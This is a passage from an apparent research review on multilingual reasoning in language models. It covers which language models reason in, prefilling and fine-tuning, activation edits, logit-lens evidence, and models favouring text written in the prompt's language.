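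Qi and colleagues also tested the opposite request, to think in English about a question in another language. This bears on Zheng and colleagues' claim that prompting struggles to overcome the pull toward the prompt's language. Given only a plain instruction, the 32B model thought in English on AIME every time for nine of the ten other question languages, and 93% of the time for Chinese. This may not refute the claim, because a model that thinks in English when told in French to think in French may have had little such pull to begin with. Zheng and colleagues also made their claim about instruction-tuned models, whereas Qi and colleagues tested only reasoning models.

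The same study includes a small fine-tuning experiment, offering a rare comparison of the two remedies. Qi and colleagues trained the 7B distilled model on 100 or 250 mathematics problems with worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, translated by GPT-4o mini into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. They then told each tuned model to think in its training language. The figures below are averages over questions in all 11 languages, for the untuned model and the models tuned on 100 and 250 examples.

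| Training language | AIME: requested language used (%) | AIME: accuracy (%) | MGSM: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 41.5 → 76.4 → 65.0 | 14.6 → 4.9 → 9.0 | 50.7 → 46.4 → 42.9 |
| Thai | 29.1 → 99.6 → 91.9 | 18.6 → 4.6 → 8.0 | 47.9 → 36.7 → 45.5 |
| Telugu | 15.8 → 99.6 → 100.0 | 24.3 → 0.2 → 0.8 | 31.7 → 5.5 → 7.8 |

Training on 100 examples changed the reasoning language almost completely in Thai and Telugu, but accuracy fell sharply, to nearly zero in Telugu. Prefilling the same 7B model cut AIME accuracy by about half, from 17.4% to 8.3%. With 250 training examples, the three tuned models averaged 5.9%, compared with 19.2% before tuning.

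The comparison favors prefilling, but it is a loose one. The prefilling average covers all 11 languages, including English and Chinese, in which the model reasons well. Fine-tuning on a few hundred machine-translated examples is also a poor substitute for fine-tuning on the scale of AdaMCoT, which moved reasoning in the easier direction as well. The experiment still shows that fine-tuning has no built-in advantage, since it can move a model into a language in which it reasons badly just as effectively as prefilling can.

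### Reasoning in several languages and selecting an answer

Forcing a single language gives up whatever the other languages might have contributed. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, estimated how much that could be. They gave three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters the same GPQA and MGSM questions in 17 languages and counted a question as solved if any of the answers was right:

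Acc@k = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ = yᵢ]

Here aᵢⱼ is the j-th of k answers to question i, and yᵢ is the correct answer. The maximum is 1 if at least one of the k answers matches yᵢ. The formula's result is an upper bound on what a perfect selector could achieve, because the formula uses the answer key to choose.

More attempts always raise this score, so Gao and colleagues compared the 17 languages with 17 attempts in English, either repeating the question with different random seeds or paraphrasing it. The multilingual upper bound on GPQA was about 90%, nearly 10 points higher than in English, although a single answer was right only about 45% of the time.

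Common methods for choosing among answers in several languages captured almost none of the possible gain in accuracy. When Qwen2.5-72B attempted each GPQA question four times, at least one answer was right on 70.0% of questions if the attempts were in four randomly chosen languages, and on 65.9% if all four were in English. But a majority vote scored only 51.7% with the four languages, compared with 53.6% with English alone.

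Gao and colleagues explain that the extra right answers often come from only one or a few languages, while most of the others are wrong. A majority vote then discards the answers that make the multilingual set valuable. Adding languages can make this worse, and the vote's accuracy on GPQA fell as the number of languages grew.

Part of the upper bound may also be luck. GPQA questions have four options, so four blind guesses include the right one 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), and 17 guesses include it more than 99% of the time. If a model is unsure and its answers vary more across languages than across English attempts, its Acc@k will rise even if no language helped it reason. No selector could recover those points, because nothing in the reasoning distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. The MGSM results are less affected by lucky guesses because the answers are numbers rather than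 options, but single answers were already about 90% right, so there was little room for improvement.

Letting the model choose the languages did not solve the problem. When the prompt allowed English, Qwen2.5-72B chose it for at least 99.7% of questions, which left little variety. The distilled R1 70B model chose English almost every time, even when the prompt excluded it. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward languages with a lot of training data. But the questions were in English, so a pull toward the prompt's language would have produced the same choices.

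Each model also judged its own answers in pairs, and the answer that won the most comparisons was kept. Llama 3.1 70B's choices depended far more on an answer's language than on its correctness. It picked the English answer 54.3% of the time when that answer was right and 45.4% when it was wrong, but picked the Hungarian answer 10.8% of the time when it was right and 13.6% when it was wrong. With these answers, judging scored 41.3%, compared with 50.9% for a simple vote.

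These results make AutoCAP's failure less surprising and suggest a different explanation for it, the difficulty of selecting among answers in several languages. Selection is hard even for models nine or ten times the size of those Zheng and colleagues used, and even with equal votes, which can't favor the prompt's language. A method that reasons once, in one well-chosen language, avoids the problem.

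### Choosing a language mode

A rule outside the model can also make the choice of language. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) compared presenting a multiple-choice question in the user's language, in English, or in both. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, and MMLU-ProX-Lite, a harder test of knowledge with ten options per question. The instruction was always in English, and the English version began "Read the passage thoroughly in English".

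Mitra and Agrawal supplied the brackets that open the answer, then read the answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the option numbers. The three modes therefore vary the language of the model's input but do not control the language of a written chain of thought.

No mode was best throughout. English helped Qwen enormously on Belebele, while on the knowledge test it usually did best with both texts. Sometimes the second text hurt, and a model that was right with one language was wrong with two. To decide when to add English, Mitra and Agrawal first run the question in the user's language and then apply a rule:

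add English if c_final < τ_final, or if ŷ_final ≠ ŷ_ens and c_ens ≥ τ_ens

The model's final answer is ŷ_final, and c_final is the probability it assigns to that answer. Averaging the predictions of several layers gives another answer, ŷ_ens, with probability c_ens. The two thresholds τ come from a small development set. The system adds English when c_final is low, or when ŷ_ens differs from ŷ_final and c_ens is high.

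The averaged layers are those with the lowest expected calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident on a group of questions and gets 60% right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps across groups, weighted by the number of questions in each.

A second rule works on whole groups of languages instead of single questions. It computes a risk index,

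RI = RF × ECE_max × (1 − H / ln |Y|)

where RF is the share of questions that Mitra and Agrawal class as reasoning failures, ECE_max is the worst calibration error in any layer, H is the average uncertainty of the predictions, and |Y| is the number of options. The index is high for a group on which the model is often wrong, badly calibrated and confident all the same. For high-risk groups, the system uses a longer prompt under which the model reasons in the user's language, then in English, and then reconciles the two.

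For Urdu and Yoruba on Belebele, the longer prompt raised accuracy by 25.1 points for Llama and 37.7 for Qwen, compared with asking questions in the user's language alone. Qwen scored 85.4% when given everything in English, 83.6% with the risk-based system and 71.1% with the question-by-question rule. English had a larger lead for Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili, with 86.6% against 63.0% for the risk-based system and 69.3% for the rule. The best case for a flexible system is Qwen on the knowledge test, where the longer prompt beat the best fixed mode by 5.3 points in the middle group (about eight of 146 questions) and 6.8 points in the lowest (about six of 92).

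Llama's results with English text are hard to interpret. Belebele has the same questions in every language, so an all-English version should produce about the same score whichever language it replaces. Qwen's scores fit this, at 87.7%, 86.6% and 85.4% for the three groups of languages, but Llama's fell from 81.8% to 65.2% and 44.3%. This may have happened because the instruction also told the model to respond in the user's language, or because the English version was incomplete. Either way, the right baseline for Llama's 25-point gain is probably much higher than 44%.

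The benchmark supplied the English text, so the system never had to translate anything. Some of the help came from outside the model, as it did with Google Translate.

### Editing activations

The run-time methods that intervene most deeply in the model change its activations rather than the text. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tried to remove the part of each activation that represents the language, on the theory that it interferes with reasoning. They tested ten open models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, in 11 languages.

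To find the language-specific part, they run many questions in each language through the model and record the activation at the last token, which is a list of d numbers. Averaging these for language l gives a mean vector:

m_l = (1/n) × Σᵢ e_lⁱ

They place the mean vectors for all the languages side by side in a matrix M, and then split it:

M ≈ Mₐ1ᵀ + MₛΓᵀ

Mₐ is a vector that all the languages share. The columns of Mₛ are a few directions along which the languages differ, and Γ gives each language's position along each direction. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the best-fitting split that keeps the shared vector at right angles to the language directions.

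When the model answers a new question, the edit subtracts whatever part of its activation h lies along the language directions:

ĥ = h − λMₛMₛᵀh

Zhao and colleagues print the two matrices in the opposite order, which does not fit the dimensions they give. The strength of the edit is λ. For example, suppose h is (3, 4) and language is encoded entirely in the first number. With λ = 1 the result is (0, 4), and with λ = 0.5 it is (1.5, 4).

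To check what they were removing, they increased the strength of the removal on Qwen2.5-7B, and the model answered more and more often in English, whatever the language of the question. For the main tests, they removed the language component in the middle layers and restored it in the higher ones so that the model could still write in the user's language. Editing only the top layers badly disrupted the output.

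On MGSM, the average score rose for all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Gains were often larger on tests of common sense and knowledge, reaching 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B on XWinograd. A rise in every model is unlikely to be due to chance, but the individual gains are small. The largest relative gain in Swahili on MGSM was a doubling, from 3.2% to 6.4%, or from 8 to 16 correct answers out of 250, although Zhao and colleagues mention Swahili scores that more than doubled.

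The edit doesn't seem to work by getting models to reason visibly in English. The model with the largest MGSM gain, a distilled R1 based on Llama 8B, responded in the question's language 84.4% of the time before and after the edit. Its score on English questions rose by 5.6 points, more than in any other language except Thai. If the benefit came only from overcoming a pull toward a weaker language, the English score should have risen little. Zhao and colleagues' broader claim, that language-specific signals interfere with reasoning, fits the English result better.

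Wang and colleagues take a different approach in INCLINE, the method their translation experiments were meant to test. Instead of removing the language component, INCLINE pushes an activation toward the one that the same sentence would have produced in English. It learns how to do this from 500 pairs of translated sentences. For each layer it finds the matrix W that best converts the activation hˢ of the original sentence into the activation hᵗ of the English one:

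W* = argmin_W Σᵢ ‖Whᵢˢ − hᵢᵗ‖²

This is ordinary least squares, the method behind fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution. For a new question, INCLINE adds the predicted English activation to the original one at the last token:

h_mix = hˢ + αW*hˢ

The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. Learning the matrices for a language took under three minutes on one processor, and answering took about 12% longer.

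INCLINE raised BLOOMZ's average score by 5.0 points on story endings, 3.6 on causes and effects and 3.3 on facts. It also raised the mathematics model's score by 3.5 points. Translating with Google first still scored higher than INCLINE on five of the seven tests where Wang and colleagues tried both, including factual questions, where it scored 73.6% and INCLINE scored 43.2%.

They also tried INCLINE on Llama 3.1 8B, the model from the Singapore example. The largest gain was in Indonesian, where accuracy at choosing story endings rose from 37.5% to 64.5%. This accounts for most of Llama's average gain over seven languages. But each story has only two possible endings, so guessing would score 50%. The unedited model's lower score suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, and the edit may have fixed that instead of improving its reasoning.

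The choice of α also raises doubts about the explanation that the model improves because its activations become more like its English ones. Wang and colleagues pick α separately for each language and task, from values between −1 and 1. The best value was positive for Spanish but negative for Chinese, so for Chinese the edit worked best when it subtracted the predicted English activation. They suggest that the difference depends on how closely each language is related to English.

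Both methods require access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely provide. Prompts work on any model, and prefilling works wherever the provider lets users write the start of the reasoning.

### Comparing run-time control with training

Two of these studies compare an edit directly with fine-tuning, and neither found one consistently better than the other. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOMZ on English training data for five tasks. Fine-tuning beat INCLINE on three of them, by more than 20 points on logical relations, and did worse on the other two. Applying INCLINE to the fine-tuned models improved the average score on all five tasks, so the two methods can work together.

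Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. The untrained model averaged 55.8% on MGSM, the edit raised this to 59.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 60.3%. Training the model to imitate a larger model's worked solutions lowered the average to 49.1%. Zhao and colleagues blame errors in the machine-translated solutions and the difficulty a small model has in copying a large one. The imitation result is weaker evidence than the others because all 11 of its language scores are multiples of ten, which would be very unlikely in a full test with MGSM's 250 questions per language. It looks as if they tested this version on only ten questions per language.

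The averages don't show that the better method depended on the language. The edit did better than reinforcement learning in English and Spanish, but in Bengali it raised accuracy from 35.2% to 40.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53.2%. A defender of fine-tuning can reply that run-time control works only where a model can already sustain reasoning in the language, and that training is needed to build that ability where it is missing.

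Qi and colleagues' results fit this reply. When told to think in Telugu, with no prefilling, the untuned 7B model did so 94.6% of the time on MGSM but got only 31.7% of the questions right. When told to think in Japanese, it did so only 58.6% of the time but got 50.7% right. The instruction worked in Telugu, but the reasoning was still poor. Training does not always provide the missing ability, though. The small Telugu training set made the model much worse, and in Swahili neither the edit nor reinforcement learning got Qwen2.5-3B above 15.2%.

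The reply matters most to people who need to read a model's reasoning in Telugu or Bengali. It is a weaker defense of AdaMCoT, because AdaMCoT mainly moves Llama's reasoning into English, a language the model can already reason in.

Prefilling would also be a simple way to run the comparison that Zheng and colleagues left out. Researchers could prefill the untuned Llama with the phrase that opens the tuned model's English reasoning, then test it on the same questions in 32 languages. If it scored as well as the tuned model, the training would have added little beyond the phrase. If it scored much worse, that would be the first good evidence that Llama needed fine-tuning.

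## The view that the stronger pull is toward English

Some researchers think a model normally works mainly in English, or in whichever language dominated its training, and that the prompt's language mostly affects the surface wording. The two previous views both treat the prompt's language as the default. But when Qi and colleagues instructed a 32B reasoning model, in French, to think in French about competition mathematics, its reasoning was nearly always in English. If these researchers are right, Llama's mistake about the Singapore expressway would come more from converting an Indonesian question into some English-like form, or converting the answer back, than from a habit of reasoning in Indonesian.

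### Looking inside with the logit lens

A language model computes in layers. Each layer updates the activation for every token, and after the last layer the model multiplies the final activation h by a matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If uₜ is the row for token t, the probability of writing t next is

P(t) = exp(uₜ · h) / Σₛ exp(uₛ · h)

Activations have the same length in every layer, so anyone with access to the weights can apply this formula to an earlier layer. The result is the token the model would rank highest if it skipped the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, called the logit lens, in 2020.

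Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens on Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave *fleur* and left its translation blank. The 7B model correctly wrote 花. But in its middle layers the lens showed "flower", even though neither the prompt nor the answer contained English.

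To test this more widely, they chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that they could compare the two probabilities directly. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, the order was clear:

- In layers 1 to 40, the lens gave an almost even spread over the whole vocabulary.
- In layers 41 to 70, the English version of the right word was the most probable.
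- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

The same order appeared in the smaller models and in a task where the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence. The detour was much weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word.

The lens misses much of what an activation contains, so its results don't establish that Llama 2 translates into English, reasons in English, and translates back. In an invented model with a two-word vocabulary, an activation might consist of three numbers, (3, 2, 9). If the row for "flower" is (1, 0, 0) and the row for 花 is (0, 1, 0), the scores are 3 and 2, and the lens gives "flower" 73% and 花 27%. The third number has no effect on either score, however large it is, but later layers can still use it, and it might even be what makes them produce Chinese.

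Real activations seem to contain much of this hidden information. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the 70B model's activations line up with the vocabulary, relative to a typical token. The figure stayed near 20% until about layer 70, then rose to 30%. They conclude that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The lens can only output tokens, so even a concept that belongs to no language appears as the nearest word.

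### Steering a model with English

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* extends the method from single words to whole sentences in four open models. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Small grammatical words such as *du* and *le* did not appear in English first. When the models wrote Mandarin, English equivalents appeared in the layers for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual of the four.

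The lens only observes, so the same study also intervenes, using steering vectors. The dataset has 72 target words, each with example sentences and open-ended prompts in five languages. The test works like this:

1. Take the model's activations for text about a target concept, and subtract its activations for contrasting text. The difference is a vector v that points toward the concept.
2. Make a separate vector for the same concept from text in each language.
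3. Give the model an open-ended prompt such as *Il a vu un* ("He saw a"), and add the vector to its activations as it writes: h ← h + γv, where γ sets the strength. A second vector encourages the desired output language.
4. Count a success if the sentence contains the target word and stays coherent.

English vectors generally worked best, even for sentences in other languages, where they outperformed vectors made from text in the output language. If French had its own separate space inside the model, French vectors should have worked best on French sentences, and if the space were neutral between languages, all the vectors should have worked about equally well.

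English steering vectors could work better even if the model's representation space favored no language. A steering vector is estimated from a small amount of text, and a model trained mostly on English may give a cleaner estimate from English sentences. Vectors for the same concept were also fairly similar across languages, which suggests that much of the space is shared.

Another experiment in the study supports a weaker claim, that English is what a model falls back on when the language is unclear. It blends the activations for the same question in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada" in Dutch and in English:

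h = α · h(Dutch) + (1 − α) · h(English)

The blend still led to the right city about as often as the original questions did, so the models seem to represent the fact and the language partly separately. But they leaned toward answering in English. This fits Zhao, Guo and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-7B answered in English more often as they removed more of its language-specific signal. INCLINE's results for Chinese suggest the opposite, since the best setting there pushed activations away from their predicted English form.

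### Answers that form before the reasoning is written

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics, which takes much more reasoning than naming a flower. Latent reasoning is computation that a model does in its activations without writing it down. Their main tests used three distilled R1 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, in 11 languages.

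They prefilled each model's reasoning so that it would reason in the prompt's language, and saved the full chain of thought. Then they kept only the first 10% of the steps, or 20%, and so on, closed the reasoning at that point and made the model answer at once. A correct answer after a short fragment could mean that the model had worked it out internally, or just that the fragment already contained it. Their score therefore discounts the second case:

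LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr

Here r is the fraction of the reasoning kept, a(r) is the accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of correct answers that had already appeared in the reasoning. If a model gets 60% right with half of its reasoning, and a quarter of those correct answers had already appeared, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

On MGSM's school problems, the 32B model scored 0.53 in English, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.45 in Chinese, but only 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu. The 7B model scored 0.38 in English and 0.08 in Swahili. On AIME's competition problems, no model scored above 0.06 in any language, so this kind of hidden reasoning occurs mostly on easy problems.

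Some of it is memory. Liu and colleagues took problems that the 32B model could solve with no written reasoning and changed one number in each. Within ten attempts, the model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems and 37% of the Swahili ones. (About a tenth of the edits left the right answer unchanged, so the true rates of recall are somewhat lower.)

They argue that latent reasoning follows an "English-centered" path, and they give two pieces of evidence. First, the logit lens shows the correct answer rising through the layers in nearly the same way in every language. But the answers are numbers, written with the same digits in all 11 languages, so these curves show only that the answer emerges at similar depths, not whether the model passes through English words.

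The second is that activations for German, Chinese and other well-represented languages closely resemble those for the same problem in English. German activations resemble English ones more than they resemble those of the remaining languages on average, but Swahili and Telugu lower that average. German might be just as close to Spanish as to English, in which case English would be one member of a cluster rather than its center.

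The Swahili and Telugu scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that the prompt's language affects only the surface. If every question reached the same English-like core intact, the model should be able to solve as many problems in Swahili as in English without writing out its reasoning.

### What models write when told which language to use

The evidence on this page comes mainly from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026). They told eight open reasoning models to think in the language of the question, then measured the share of sentences in the reasoning that were in that language. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, has the same main findings. The team shares several members with the latent reasoning team but has no connection to the activation edits by Zhao, Guo and colleagues. Each cell of the table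 gives the result for MGSM first, then the result for a general-knowledge test based on MMLU.

| Sentences in the requested language (%) | German | French | Swahili | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, Qwen 7B | 96 / 95 | 97 / 91 | 23 / 7 | 86 / 87 |
| Distilled R1, Qwen 14B | 89 / 17 | 98 / 17 | 42 / 8 | 90 / 85 |
| Distilled R1, Qwen 32B | 97 / 87 | 97 / 5 | 84 / 40 | 92 / 88 |
| Distilled R1, Llama 70B | 92 / 5 | 96 / 10 | 90 / 6 | 81 / 86 |
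| Qwen3-32B | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 76 / 81 |

When the models did not follow the instruction, they usually wrote in English and occasionally in Chinese. Qwen3-32B almost never followed it in German, French or Swahili. The Llama-based model followed it on school mathematics but mostly reasoned in another language on general knowledge, so compliance on one test does not reliably predict compliance on another.

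Among the three distilled Qwen models, the larger ones kept to the prompt's language less. On general-knowledge questions in Indonesian, the smallest model wrote 92% of its sentences in Indonesian, the middle one 17% and the largest 5%. With prefilling, the two larger models wrote 98% of their sentences in Indonesian, so they could reason in the language but mostly did not by default.

However, these models can also stay in some languages other than English. Qwen3-32B wrote 96% of its sentences in Russian when told to use Russian on MGSM. Shafique and Marchisio found much the same in a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which strayed from the requested language when it was Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu, but not when it was Russian or Chinese. They worded their instruction differently, so a quirk in the wording of one Russian instruction is unlikely to explain both results.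 "A default to English" describes these models fairly well, but something made Russian an exception.

### Swapping and translating the reasoning

A model that reasons in Telugu and gets the wrong answer may have reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned well and then failed to make use of Telugu text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues separated these possibilities by moving chains of thought, which they call traces, from one language to another. The swap works as follows:

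1. Prefill the reasoning so that the model reasons about each problem in each of the 11 languages, and save every trace.
2. Take a problem in one language, say Chinese, and insert the trace that the model wrote for the same problem in another, say Telugu.
3. Make the model answer immediately, with no further reasoning.
4. Repeat for every pair of languages and compare the accuracies.

The translation design adds a step after the first, in which Google Translate turns every saved trace into English. Apart from translation errors, this changes only the language of the traces.

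The table gives results for the 14B distilled model on MGSM. Each figure is an unweighted average of the published accuracies over the 11 question languages.

| Language in which the model wrote the trace | Accuracy with original trace (%) | Accuracy with trace in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82.6 | 83.0 |
| Chinese | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| German | 80.6 | 81.7 |
| Bengali | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Swahili | 30.7 | 32.4 |
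| Telugu | 38.5 | 35.4 |

Accuracy depended much more on the source of the trace than on the language of the question. It was 40% for Chinese questions with Telugu traces and 87% for Telugu questions with Chinese traces. With Chinese traces, accuracy was between 83% and 88% for nine of the eleven question languages, and 74% for German and French.

Translating the traces into English made almost no difference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues write that Swahili and Telugu traces usually helped more after translation, and they see this as a sign that the model makes better use of English text. Their figures show an improvement only for Swahili, where the gain was between 0 and 3 points depending on the question's language. Telugu traces did worse in English for ten of the eleven question languages. Even the Swahili gain is doubtful, because scores for the English traces, which needed no translation,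 also moved by up to 3 points between the two runs.

So the Swahili and Telugu traces were poor because of their content. A finished trace usually contains an answer, and the model can mostly copy it, whatever the surrounding language. The model goes wrong earlier, while reading the question and writing the steps.

The runs without prefilling suggest that much of the loss in accuracy comes from failing to understand the question. When told to think in Telugu on MGSM, the 14B model wrote only 2% of its sentences in Telugu, yet it still got only 40% of the problems right, compared with 93% in English. It got 85% of the Telugu questions right when it was given traces written for the English versions. BLOOMZ showed a similar pattern, doing far better on factual questions after Google Translate had put them into good English.

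Zhao, Liu and colleagues also changed one number in the last sentence of each trace to see whether the model would copy the mistake. The 32B distilled model copied it in 12% of cases in English and 40% to 61% in the other ten languages. This fits the finding that its latent reasoning is strong in English, since a model that has already worked out the answer can ignore a wrong number. But the Llama-based 70B model copied the mistake more often in English (24%) than in Chinese (7%).

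### Harder problems and the switch of language

The difficulty of a problem can decide which language a model reasons in. Shafique and Marchisio, in August 2026, tested eight open models on PolyMath, a set of mathematics problems at four levels that run from school exercises to the hardest olympiad questions. As before, they told the models to reason and answer in the language of the question. They found four patterns in the reasoning language:

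- It can stay where it should. Phi-4-mini-reasoning kept to English on English problems at every level, while its accuracy fell from 94% to 14%.
- It can be wrong from the start. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic at any level.
- It can drift. The 7B distilled R1 model went from 97.1% Russian at the lowest level to 86.7% at the highest.
- It can collapse. The same model went from 99.2% Telugu to 11.7% between the first level and the second.

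As in Bengali, the collapse in Telugu came with higher accuracy, even though the problems were harder. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 41.9% in Telugu and from 4.5% to 35.7% in Swahili. Either switching languages helped a great deal, or the second level is easier for these models for a reason unrelated to the switch. For instance, advanced problems may contain more notation and less prose, which would leave less Swahili for the model to misread and less Swahili in the prompt to keep it writing in that language.

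When the 7B distilled model was allowed to reason in any language, the language consistency of its answers still fell below 90% for six of eight languages at the top level, the same number as before.

### How the two pulls fit together

Most of the apparent conflict with Zheng and colleagues comes from the kind of model tested. They used instruction-tuned models, which tend to write their steps in the prompt's language, whereas the models that switch to English are nearly all reasoning models. Shafique and Marchisio come closest to a controlled comparison, because two of their reasoning models have instruction-tuned counterparts. On the hardest problems, the Instruct version of Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed above 90% consistency in its responses for all eight languages, while the Thinking version fell below 90% in its reasoning for five. Phi-4-mini-reasoning fell below 90% in both its reasoning and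 its answers for six languages, and Phi-4-mini-instruct fell below 90% for one.

Llama shows a similar contrast. Zhao, Liu and colleagues told the distilled R1 model based on an 8B Llama 3 to write in Indonesian when answering general-knowledge questions, but it wrote only 20% of its sentences in Indonesian. Training for long reasoning probably causes the switch to English, since most of the open data for this training is in English.

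These comparisons all measure how well the models follow an instruction about language. A cleaner test of the default would be to ask both sibling models the same Indonesian questions without telling them which language to use.

The results from inside the network don't contradict Zheng and colleagues either. Llama 3.1 70B internally represented "water" before producing *eau*, and still wrote a French sentence. A model can have English-leaning middle layers and write every step of its reasoning in the prompt's language. An English default also doesn't determine which of two conflicting sources a model will favor, because the language it reasons in and the weight it gives each source are separate properties.

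The studies do disagree on at least one result. Three teams told the 7B distilled R1 model to reason in Telugu about school mathematics. Qi and colleagues found that it did so 94.6% of the time, and Shafique and Marchisio found 99.2%, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that only 34% of its sentences were in Telugu. Zhao's team counted sentences, whereas the others classified whole chains of reasoning. This could explain some of the gap but can't easily explain all of it, because the sentence-counting method recognized 96% of the sentences as Telugu when the team prefilled the reasoning. The exact prompt may matter more than any of the three teams allowed for.

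All of these experiments used open models, so they can't settle whether the leading closed models also default to English.

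## Do models give more weight to text in the prompt's language?

Zheng and colleagues observed that a model gives extra voting weight to the prompt's language, but they published no numbers to support this. Better evidence comes from experiments in which models choose between conflicting facts, cite documents or judge answers. None of these experiments has a model weigh its own chains of thought, so they test the claim only by analogy.

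### Conflicting facts

The swap test with the invented band Cinderfax comes closest to isolating the effect of language. Östling and Kurfalı ran it in April 2026 on 12 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. The planted sentences name the band's vocalist, a newspaper's editor, a company's chief executive and an organization's chairman.

A model is given one article in Russian and another in German, then the same two articles with their languages swapped. If it names the man from the Russian article both times, that counts as one win for Russian over German.

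A model may also change its answer erratically whenever the text changes, but such accidents should help both languages equally, like coin tosses. If n tests end in a win for one language or the other, the probability that a given language wins at least k of them by luck is

P(K ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) / 2ⁿ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n. With GPT-5.2, English beat Chinese by 72 to 5. Doubling the probability, since either language could have led, still gives less than one in a thousand trillion. Chinese beat Russian by 39 to 23, and luck alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a preference.

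Östling and Kurfalı write that something other than language decided at least 90% of cases. This appears to be an arithmetic error, because they divide the wins for a single pair of languages by 1,200, the number of tests for all ten pairs. Each pair has only 120 tests, so GPT-5-mini's 97 wins in tests of English against Russian are 81%, not 8%. Across all the languages, the share of tests that ended in a win averages 32%. This is an upper limit on the influence of language, because a model that named one of the two men at random would follow the same language twice in half of the tests.

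The next table gives that share for each model, and how often a text won when the question was in the text's language and when it was in a different one. The last two columns are unweighted averages of the published percentages for the five languages, using the longest texts.

| Model | Tests ending in a win for a language (%) | Text wins, question in its language (%) | Text wins, question in another language (%) |
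|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 77 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53 | 84 | 44 |
| GPT-5-nano | 40 | 65 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 86 | 46 |
| Command R7B | 36 | 92 | 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33 | 79 | 45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32 | 72 | 47 |
| Ministral 8B | 31 | 93 | 42 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23 | 66 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19 | 77 | 49 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 15 | 86 | 37 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 66 | 34 |

All 12 models favored text in the prompt's language. In 55 of the 60 combinations of model and language, the text did best when the question was in the same language, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

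The pull is roughly the share of tests multiplied by the difference between the last two columns. For GPT-5.2, this is 0.54 × (0.77 − 0.42), so asking the question in a text's language makes the model about 19 percentage points more likely to follow that text. The average over the 12 models is about 12 points, with a range from 3 for Yi to 21 for GPT-5-mini. Yi's figure is low partly because the model often failed to find either name.

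Some languages also did well or badly regardless of the question's language. Russian text was favored in only about 5% of its comparisons when the question was in another language, but in 60% when the question was in Russian. Spelling might explain some of this. The Chinese articles keep the invented names in Latin letters. If the Russian articles put them in Cyrillic, the names in a Russian question would match the spelling in the Russian article, while the names in any other question would match the spelling in the competing article.

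English did best with the two larger OpenAI models. With GPT-5.2, when the question was in Chinese, English texts won 88% of their contests and Chinese texts won 69%. GPT-5-nano tended to favor other languages over English, and English texts won only 40% of their contests even when the question was in English. Across all the models, Chinese had a slight advantage in the longest texts, which were about 25,000 words. It had no advantage in texts of 1,000 words, where English beat German and Turkish.

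Users would rarely have noticed this, because GPT-5.2 mentioned both names in only 13 of 2,400 answers about the longest texts. That was partly because the prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name." Without that sentence, GPT-5.2 mentioned both names in 37% of its answers about the short texts, and GPT-5-nano in 12%.

Östling and Kurfalı set the reasoning models to their lowest effort, so longer reasoning might detect more of the conflicts. All the articles were either English originals or machine translations of them, which could have helped or hurt the English versions.

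### Citing documents

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever searches a collection and ranks the documents, and then a language model, called the generator, reads the top few and writes an answer. Either component can favor a language.

*Linguistic Nepotism* tests the generator alone, using six open models and 270 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question comes with a few relevant English documents. The test works like this:

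1. OpenAI's o3 model writes a short answer in which each sentence cites one document by number.
2. A filter removes doubtful citations. At least two of three other models must agree that the cited document supports the sentence best, and a classifier must find that the document implies it. This leaves 792 sentences.
3. Google Translate puts the cited document into another language, and the other documents stay in English.
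4. The model under test reads the question, the documents and the sentence, up to the bracket that opens the citation. It scores a point if the most probable next token is the right document number.

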